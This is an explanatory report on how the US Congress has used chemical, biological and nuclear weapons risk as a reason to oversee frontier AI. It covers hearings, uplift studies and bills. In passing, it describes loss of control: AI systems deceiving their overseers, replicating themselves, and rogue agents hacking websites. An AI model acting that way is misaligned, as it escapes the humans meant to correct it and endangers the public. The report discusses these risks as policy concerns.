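# How the US Congress took up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk as a reason to oversee frontier AI

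## What Congress can do about AI, and what counts as a weapons risk

Since 2023, members of the US Congress from both parties have argued that the federal government should oversee the most capable artificial intelligence models because such a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. This report calls that argument the weapons frame. Other arguments for oversight concern fraud, bias, privacy, elections, jobs and the loss of human control over AI systems. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills in the two chambers by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Few introduced bills become law.

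### The terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the US government's usual grouping of mass-casualty weapons. A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. CBRN does not include cyberattacks, but drafters often list them alongside it. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) wrote to Senate colleagues about four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear (Senator Reed's office, 2024). The bill that grew out of the letter added radiological weapons.

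A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, but a company has to know beforehand whether a rule applies to it. Drafters have therefore used a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which a model falls under the rule. The usual figure is 10^26, which a data center running at 10^20 operations a second would reach in a million seconds, or about twelve days. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, but it is a weak indicator of what the finished model can do. The four senators wanted officials to revisit the number as the technology advanced.

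Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model, compared with what they could do without it. This comparison matters more than how alarming any single answer is. The senators described the idea without using the word. They cited a writer, Matt Korda, who had gotten a language model to give instructions for a dirty bomb. Korda acknowledged that the first answers contained information widely available online, but said further questions produced more precise estimates. The senators also acknowledged that a dedicated person, particularly one with expertise, could already find much of the relevant material on biological weapons. They worried about a single tool that gathers this knowledge and lets non-experts get it with simple prompts. Testimony about uplift therefore needs to measure what people can do both with the model and without it, because the first measurement alone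 can't show whether the model made a difference.

### Three worries that speeches run together

Weapons risk in the strict sense is the risk of misuse, in which a model helps a terrorist or hostile state seeking a weapon by supplying some of the know-how. Remedies include testing models before release and building in safeguards against dangerous requests. Others lie outside AI, such as having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen customers' orders.

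AI in command of weapons is a different risk, in which a government gives software authority over its own arsenal. Nobody involved needs to be malicious, and safeguards on a public chatbot would not prevent it. The natural remedy is a rule for the military, and the Pentagon already has one as internal policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, examines this phrase. It is loose enough to allow a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the directive's review process when there is an urgent military need.

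Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot readily stop. It may involve neither a weapon nor a human attacker. Evaluators test for it by examining how the model behaves, for instance whether it deceives the people overseeing it. A model could pass every test of weapons knowledge and still fail these tests.

These worries overlap, since an AI system out of control might use weapons, and a military that delegates launch decisions to software is exposed to any fault in it. But a senator who warns of both an engineered pandemic and runaway machines is making two separate arguments, and a colleague may accept one without accepting the other.

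### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and later texts in Congress borrowed from it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such a risk: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition therefore covered both misuse and loss of control. Developers had to report to the government on their training plans, the security of their models and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful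 behavior, but they did not need the government's permission to release a model. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty began at 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate part of the order, on CBRN threats and especially biological weapons, gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone produce such weapons and had the Defense Department commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies.

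President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, along with 77 other presidential actions. The stated purpose in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) focused on diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and did not mention AI. Trump issued his own order on advanced models in June 2026. It asks companies to take part in a voluntary review before release and concentrates on cyber capabilities. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that the order left agencies to define "covered frontier model". A president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, but removing a statute generally takes another act of Congress, which is one reason it matters whether Congress has passed any.

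### How a bill moves

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee with authority over the subject. Many bills get no further, because committees receive far more than they can study. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The chair may call a hearing, where invited witnesses speak and take questions. A hearing can cover a general topic with no bill attached, and a bill can advance without a hearing. The markup matters more. At this meeting, members amend the text and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the proposal to win, so a bill that leaves committee has passed a meaningful test, though it may still never reach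 a floor vote.

In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, a faster procedure that limits debate to forty minutes and bars floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Opponents can keep talking, or threaten to, until three-fifths of the Senate (usually 60 senators) vote for cloture, which limits further consideration to thirty hours. Passing a bill takes only a simple majority, but reaching the final vote usually takes 60 votes. Since one party seldom holds that many seats, sponsors of most bills need votes from the other party.

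Both chambers then have to agree on the same text, and the president has to accept it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely succeeds.

All this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. The 119th Congress convened on January 3, 2025, and any bill that has not become law when that Congress finally adjourns dies. Its supporters then have to reintroduce it and start over, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History*. By November 9, 2026, only weeks remained, according to Federal News Network's *The current Congress still has several weeks left to govern*.

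Having a sponsor from each party helps a bill at several of these points but doesn't guarantee that it gets past any of them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill, S. 2938, to set up a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026. The senators' letter cited swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites, which is an argument about loss of control and cyberattacks more than CBRN weapons. The timing looked favorable, because current and former employees of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with fears of existential risk, and several other cross-party efforts had begun within a week. But House Speaker Mike Johnson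 had signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a six-week recess running past Election Day, and President Trump was dismissing the urgency of any federal rules.

### Why must-pass bills carry other things

Members can get around some of these obstacles by taking provisions that would stall as separate bills and attaching them to bills that have to pass, or at least always do. Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, describes how members in the nineteenth century attached controversial "riders" to spending bills because the government needed the money, and how both chambers then wrote rules to stop the practice, without lasting success.

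The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is now Congress's preferred legislative vehicle. It sets policy for the Defense Department each year and authorizes its spending. Congress could technically do without it, since separate appropriations acts provide the money, and Congress often lets other authorizations lapse. It had last passed one for the State Department in 2002, Chuzi found, and for fiscal year 2020 it appropriated about $332 billion to programs whose authorizations had expired. But it has passed a defense authorization act for 64 fiscal years in a row through 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Chuzi attributes this record to bipartisan habits, close work among committee staff, the committees' concentration on one bill, and irregular procedures that keep a minority from blocking it.

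Because the act keeps passing, members of Congress attach unrelated measures to it. The final text for fiscal year 2026 included a provision on federal survivor benefits when firefighters die of job-related cancers, taken from a bill with 175 House cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Larger policies have also passed this way. Basumallik and colleagues mention the fiscal 2019 act, which effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

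Putting an AI provision in the defense authorization act affects what it is likely to require, because the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the act and their authority covers the Defense Department. A former official who had worked at both State and Defense told Chuzi that when a Senate Armed Services staffer drafts legislation, "it always starts with 'the Secretary of Defense shall'". An AI provision drafted that way instructs the Pentagon but not the companies that build the models. The act could still include a duty on AI companies, as it included the firefighters' benefits. But that duty would touch other committees' territory, and it would have to survive the negotiation between the two chambers, where a provision that only one of them has adopted can be dropped. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the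 act for fiscal year 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### A scale of uptake

Members of Congress can take up weapons risk as a reason to oversee AI in several ways, some much stronger than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on what their wording would require anyone to do.

| Form | What it involves | Who must act |
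|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A witness describes the danger at a hearing | Nobody |
| Finding | The text of a bill records the danger as a fact | Nobody, even if the bill becomes law |
| Study mandate | An agency must assess the danger, plan for it or report on it | The agency |
| Duty on a government department | A department must change its own conduct, for example by keeping a human in a weapons decision | The department |
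| Binding duty on developers | Companies must test, report, secure their models or seek approval, on pain of penalties or a block on release | AI companies |

It also matters whether a text was only introduced, left committee, passed one chamber or both, or became law. How far a text got often doesn't match how strong it is. A bill that would license every frontier model binds nobody while it waits for a markup, whereas a mandate for even a modest study is law if it is part of an enacted defense bill. Cosponsors show who was willing to be associated with a proposal, but not how strong it is or how far it got.

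Some government actions don't fit neatly into the table. The committee reports that accompany the NDAA often direct an official to do something by a certain date. According to the Congressional Research Service, these directions have no legal force, but agencies generally treat them as mandates, so they belong a little below a study mandate. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government, but it came from the president, not Congress, and lasted less than fifteen months.

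## The 2023 Senate hearings on AI and biological weapons

In the second half of 2023, witnesses before four Senate committees and at one closed meeting of senators discussed how AI models might help people make biological weapons. The first and most specific warning came on July 25, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law roughly when he thought the danger might arrive. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The other two witnesses were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Senate Judiciary Committee published the official transcript as *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

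### Amodei's forecast

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present. In the medium term, people might misuse models that had become good at science and engineering. Later still, models might threaten humanity as they became "truly autonomous". He focused his opening statement on the medium-term risks, which he considered both close and severe, and specifically on those involving biology.

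Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in a textbook, and that this need for specialized expertise helps keep the country safe from attacks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the models of mid-2023 could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, which would enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. When Hawley later asked what Congress should do right away, Amodei named 2025 or 2026 as the years to aim for on biological risk, with "some chance of 2024".

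Amodei's argument assumes that a lack of knowledge, rather than of skill, materials or desire, is a large part of what holds attackers back. Another witness disputed that assumption in September. The argument also depends on a trend continuing and on a study whose detailed results Amodei did not give in his oral testimony. He was careful to forecast only what models would be able to do, not that an attack would happen.

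Amodei asked for protection of chips and models from theft, a binding requirement that developers' new models pass safety tests before release, and money for research on testing, a science he called "in its infancy". Outside experts and government national security specialists would run some of the tests. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one took charge. He also saw testing as a "scaffolding" for other concerns, because the same regime could check for misinformation now, biological risks in two or three years, and models that copy themselves later.

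Bengio and Russell wanted regulation too, mainly because they feared losing control of AI. Bengio said that systems like ChatGPT had led him and other prominent researchers to cut their estimates of how long AI would take to match human intelligence, from decades or even centuries to perhaps a few years or decades. He asked for licenses, far more safety research, and secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to develop countermeasures against "rogue" AI. He roughly estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely.

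Russell had spent most of the previous decade working on how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He proposed a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves. He also wanted to ban algorithms that can decide to kill people, "particularly when attached to nuclear weapons", and to force the recall of any system that broke the rules. His examples of violations included defaming a real person and helping terrorists build biological weapons.

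Blumenthal tended to treat misuse by people and autonomous AI as a single danger. He told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and he imagined a machine that might develop a pandemic virus on its own. But Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing models. He put truly autonomous systems further off, though perhaps not by much, and Bengio replied that the wait could be a few years or a couple of decades. Blumenthal wanted a new agency with real enforcement power, and he listed licensing for companies doing high-risk AI work among the ideas gaining bipartisan support. Either measure could address both dangers, so he had little reason to separate them. He and Hawley included licensing in a joint outline that September.

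### What the senators asked about

Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) that senators of both parties had concentrated on the biological threat. In the transcript, however, four senators asked questions and only Blumenthal brought up biological weapons. Neither of the two Republicans who spoke mentioned them.

| Senator | Subjects of questions on July 25, 2023 |
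|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Elections; countermeasures against dangerous AI, including biological threats; foreign competitors; shutdown mechanisms and incident reports; who should test models; open-source models |
| Hawley (Republican) | Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI; chips, China and Taiwan; the pay of contractors in Kenya; payment for personal data |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Fake election videos; phone scams with cloned voices; control over one's own name, image and voice; researchers' access to social media data |
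| Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Consumer privacy; whether the industry can regulate itself; musicians and other artists |

Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley listed his priorities as "workers; kids; consumers; and national security", and said a world in which two or three corporations control AI would be a "true nightmare". He pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, reported in the press as $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company. Amodei said this sounded broadly correct and that Google controlled no board seats. On national security, Hawley asked where companies make their chips and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply. He also read out what Kenyan workers had been paid to screen violent and sexual material for ChatGPT, which was between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour.

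Both parties were willing to regulate AI companies that afternoon, and Blumenthal said there was "bipartisan unanimity" that the country needed federal guidance. But they did not agree on why, and weapons risk was one of at least half a dozen reasons raised.

### The claim in other committees

The warning came up again, briefly, at the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on September 7. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, told senators that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". Stevens was an associate director of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's research centers. The warning takes up two lines of his eight-page statement, most of which argues for an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, centered on the department's laboratories. He added that those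 laboratories could also develop ways to assess the risks of other developers' models.

David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, likewise offered the department's help in testing advanced models, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). The warning therefore came with a claim to a larger role and budget. It was also one of many topics at the hearing, which included competition with China, misinformation, supercomputers and natural disasters, according to FedScoop's *At Senate hearing, lawmakers zero in on federal AI research goals, risks* (2023). John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, wanted the laboratories to take the threat from China seriously, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Barrasso* (2023).

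Weapons were more central to a September 19 hearing on technology and national security, held by a Homeland Security subcommittee under Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The transcript is the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Hassan said that Congress had given less attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons, than to other public safety risks from AI. Romney, the ranking member, said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful.

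Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organization RAND and a former White House official, went further than Amodei. He testified that existing AI was "already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics, and that without safeguards a lone actor would eventually be able to kill millions. Hassan then asked him about a researcher's claim, made at a Senate forum the week before, that a few hours' work and $800 had been enough to get Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon. Alstott said that there was a risk and that his colleagues were still working out how large it was. RAND had not yet finished an experiment comparing teams that had AI models with teams that did not.

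His two answers can both be true only if a model can be "assisting" an attacker without giving any uplift. RAND's experiment was meant to measure that uplift, but Alstott had no result to report.

Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the worry about chatbots might prove overdone. He said the information barrier to dangerous biology was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA sequences and managing the country's genomic data better, probably deserved higher priority. The central disagreement in the 2023 testimony was over how much protection this barrier still gave. Amodei thought that hard-to-find knowledge still protected the public. Alstott called information barriers the last ones left for biological weapons, since an attacker doesn't need a rare material like the fissile material in a nuclear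 bomb. If Murdick was right, a chatbot could add little to the information already available.

The third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried several times in the 1990s to develop and use biological weapons. Either side could cite the case, because the cult failed but completed many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists.

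Alstott's written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), contained six proposals. He wanted operators of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips to report them to the government and to know who was using them. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect it from theft. These models would also be independently assessed before training, during training and before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could hold back any that failed. A fourth proposal would let companies share safety problems in confidence. The last two would require companies that make synthetic DNA to know their customers and screen longer sequences for dangerous ones. Murdick also supported screening, which would help whether or not AI made the information easier to find. Six weeks later,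 Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but left out the power to hold a model back.

Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that even this might be an overstatement. He doubted that senators could draft rules for each stage of AI development, so he asked whom to put in charge. Alstott answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear authority over a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested an independent agency or the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Romney returned to the question of who should be in charge the following spring, in a letter he wrote with three colleagues.

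Hassan also asked about fentanyl, drones and quantum sensors, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted a definition of "responsible AI" and rules for government data. In his closing remarks, Alstott told the senators that Americans hold diverse values but largely agree on national security and public safety, so these would be a good place for a new government function to start.

On November 8 a subcommittee of the Senate health committee took up the subject. Tom Inglesby, a public health specialist, recommended that Congress give the health department the power to require screening of everyone who buys synthetic DNA or RNA. He also asked for a rapid assessment of whether the new executive order was enough to deal with the most serious biological risks.

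### The closed forum of December 6

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized a series of meetings on AI, called Insight Forums, with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The eighth, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The discussion was closed, but his office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside participants, including Bengio, Russell and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and links to their statements.

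The most detailed public evidence for Amodei's forecast came from Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Casagrande (2023) explained in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* that Anthropic had first approached his firm to test its models. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a person would need to make a biological weapon and asked each one at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time.

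Gryphon then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to compare newer models with versions that simulated those of several months or a year earlier. The simulated older versions did significantly worse. This is evidence for Amodei's extrapolation, the part of his argument that most needed evidence. Casagrande wrote that his firm would probably have judged the risk low if it had done the study a year earlier, and that a year after the study, models that could truly help an attacker might already be available.

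Casagrande acknowledged that these tests did not compare the models with a search engine or a library. He described the experiment that RAND was running with Gryphon's help, in which teams planned an attack on paper. Teams with a language model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and conceded that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to measure how much models would help.

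His statement also makes the three witnesses' testimony that year look less independent, because much of it probably came from the same small body of work. Amodei had based his July warning on six months of work with outside biosecurity experts. Casagrande's firm had been working with AI developers since February, at first for Anthropic, and was helping with a RAND experiment that Alstott had pointed to in September.

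Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California who served with Young on a national commission on biotechnology, had been raising this weakness whenever he met people testing models for biological dangers, asking them how much of the information was already on the internet. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, Titus (2023) reported that to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. He wanted Congress to establish baselines first. He also described a doomsday scenario that he thought people rarely discussed, in which fear leads to needless limits on AI in biology, drug development slows, and people die as a result.

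Malo Bourgon's case for regulation did not mention biological weapons. Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) accepted that present-day systems posed no existential threat, but argued that developers would probably soon build machines that outperform people at most mental tasks, that nobody understands how such systems work well enough to give them the right goals, and that the most likely outcome of building them anyway is human extinction. He told participants during the discussion that the approach of the last fifty years would not work for these systems, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

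Bourgon's immediate requests overlapped with those of the biosecurity witnesses. He wanted a licensing office, mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and government power to stop development in a national security emergency. He also asked for a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition whose members would commit not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Amodei's argument does not support such a coalition. His plan would allow the sale of a model that passed every biological test, but Bourgon would still want to stop a company from training a much smarter one.

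Others at the forum rejected the premise. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people were predicting the end of humanity with little or no data, and that the resulting alarm could lead to misguided rules. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, said in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that it was misleading to claim AI developers are playing God. Okezue Bell, president of a group called Fidutam, instead argued that talk of doomsday should not stop at bioweapons and all-powerful machines, because "digital sweatshops" and unjust algorithms could also endanger democracy. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that participants were split on how seriously to take the existential threat.

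### How the forecast has held up

RAND published its final results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest 2024). This appears to be the experiment that Alstott and Casagrande had described. RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack (Walsh 2024, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). All of them could use the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. According to the report's abstract, the language models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This main conclusion did not reflect the advantage in operational planning that Casagrande had reported a month earlier.

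Walsh thought RAND had overstated the result, since the experiment tested only whether people could write a plan. The experiment also used the models of 2023, while Amodei's forecast was about later ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, run once those models existed. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, almost exactly two years after Amodei testified, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

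Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that depended most on exact biological detail, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

More members of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent, just short of statistical significance), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

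The main comparison is weak because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling a beginner's small chance of success would hardly matter for most technologies, but it might for a pandemic weapon.

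Even so, the result counts against the strong version of the forecast. If the AI of mid-2025 had filled in all the missing pieces for a beginner, far more than four people in 77 should have finished, especially since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. The trial does not show how much AI helps people with some scientific training, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. It also does not cover models released since, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst case.

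Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people usually pick up by working alongside someone who has it. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb. The trial gives their argument some support. Its designers had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells because they lacked tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

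Developers have since acted as if the forecast might be right. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, designed for models that could substantially help a person with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, though it had not established that it did. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution and classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Both decisions fall within the years that Amodei gave the Senate. The companies made these judgments under their own rules, and one of them was Amodei's own company. The decisions are better evidence of how worried the developers were than of how much the models help.

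By 2025 the forecast looked fairly accurate about knowledge. Hong and colleagues cite work in which leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. No one has yet proven that such models would enable many more people to carry out an attack.

### The dispute over money and networks

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said this network was steering Congress toward speculative, long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. In December Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had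 helped draft Executive Order 14110. Another report, in February 2024, covered lobbying on extinction risk by groups with similar backers.

The criticism partly applies to the hearings. Witnesses who share funders may agree for reasons other than the evidence, and funding can influence which dangers experts study. No comparable research program supported Bell's concern about digital sweatshops.

RAND's standing reply, in a footnote to Alstott's testimony, is that it screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires staff to disclose them and names the funders of its published research, and that Alstott was speaking only for himself. A better answer is that RAND published a study finding no measurable change in the risk four months after its own scientist had told senators that AI could already assist a biological attack. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model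 Forum, an industry body, backed the 2026 laboratory trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but the trial did not find the effect that would have best supported their concerns.

Outside organizations have long paid for scientists to work as fellows in Congress, which is short of technical staff. Allen described a "dramatic shortage of AI talent" in the government offices that he and Alstott had recently left, and Romney said that he and his colleagues could barely use their smartphones. Offices that lack expertise will take it from whoever offers it, and in 2023 the people worried about catastrophic risk offered it. The skeptics had interests of their own. Casado's firm invests in technology companies that new rules might burden.

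## Bills ordering studies of AI-assisted biological and chemical threats

On July 18, 2023, a week before Dario Amodei testified about the same danger, Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two bills on AI-assisted biological and chemical threats. The bills would direct the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to examine whether AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and to prepare for that possibility. They placed no duties on AI companies. Markey said in the announcement that protecting the nation's health security "isn't a Democrat or Republican issue" (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023). Both senators sat on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee (HELP), which handles public health preparedness.

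### What the Markey-Budd bills ordered

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, S. 2399, would require the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, the HHS official responsible for health emergencies, to assess whether advances in AI, including open-source models, could be used "intentionally or unintentionally" to develop new pathogens, bioweapons or chemical weapons. The official would then have to take "strategic initiatives" to address the risk. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 4702, according to the law firm Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

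The bill set no deadline. Budd's office told the public that the official would report to Congress, but the bill provides only that the work "may include" adding a summary to the National Health Security Strategy, an existing HHS document. The official could therefore have complied without publishing anything.

The companion bill, S. 2346, was more specific. It would give the HHS secretary 180 days to send Congress a strategy for addressing AI misuse, after consulting AI experts and companies that make vaccines and other countermeasures. The strategy would have to set goals and ways of measuring progress, identify gaps in public health capabilities, and cover at least two dangers: biological weapons, and viruses and bacteria designed to resist treatment. The bill did not require it to cover chemical weapons, although the sponsors mentioned them in their statements. AGORA, a public database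 of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the text as *S. 2346 (Public Health Response to AI)* (2023) and classes it as applying mainly to the government.

One bill required a strategy within six months, but the other set no deadline for the risk assessment, so the secretary might have had to finish the strategy before anyone had established how large the threat was.

The sponsors offered little evidence of how large the threat was. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, a press release from Sen. Ted Budd's office, cited two studies as background. A paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* described using AI to design highly toxic compounds, and a study by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots could help people without laboratory training develop pandemic viruses. The release did not compare what such people could do with and without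 a chatbot, and neither bill ordered such a comparison.

### A smaller study inside a larger bill

On July 20, two days after the announcement, the HELP Committee approved S. 2333, a bill to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the law behind many federal programs for health emergencies. The bill had sponsors from both parties, including Romney. The committee included a version of Markey and Budd's idea as Section 407, which required HHS to seek a contract within 45 days for a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

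The study had a broader subject than the Markey-Budd bills. According to AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407 ("AI Threats to Health Security")* (2023), the study would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with ways AI might protect against them. But the committee had replaced a continuing duty to assess the risk and act on it with one outside study. The National Academies would have two years to report, and HHS another year to tell Congress what it had done in response. Amodei had named 2025 or 2026 as the years to prepare for, but if Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2023, the study could have arrived as late as February 2026 and the HHS report a year after that.

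Markey and Eshoo had just introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The committee put a weaker version in the same bill, directing HHS to update its screening guidance, according to a second release from the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2023).

Bernie Sanders, the committee's chair, formally reported S. 2333 to the Senate on September 6, 2023. According to LegiList's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), the bill was placed on the Senate's calendar but advanced no further. It died when that Congress ended. The AI study was one of 50 sections in the committee's bill, alongside sections on mosquito control and drug shortages, so it could not become law through this bill unless the rest did.

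The preparedness law's core authorities expired in 2023, and Congress had not renewed them three years later. On November 24, 2026, less than six weeks before the 119th Congress was due to end, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another renewal bill. In *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Dunn pointed to Ebola outbreaks, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

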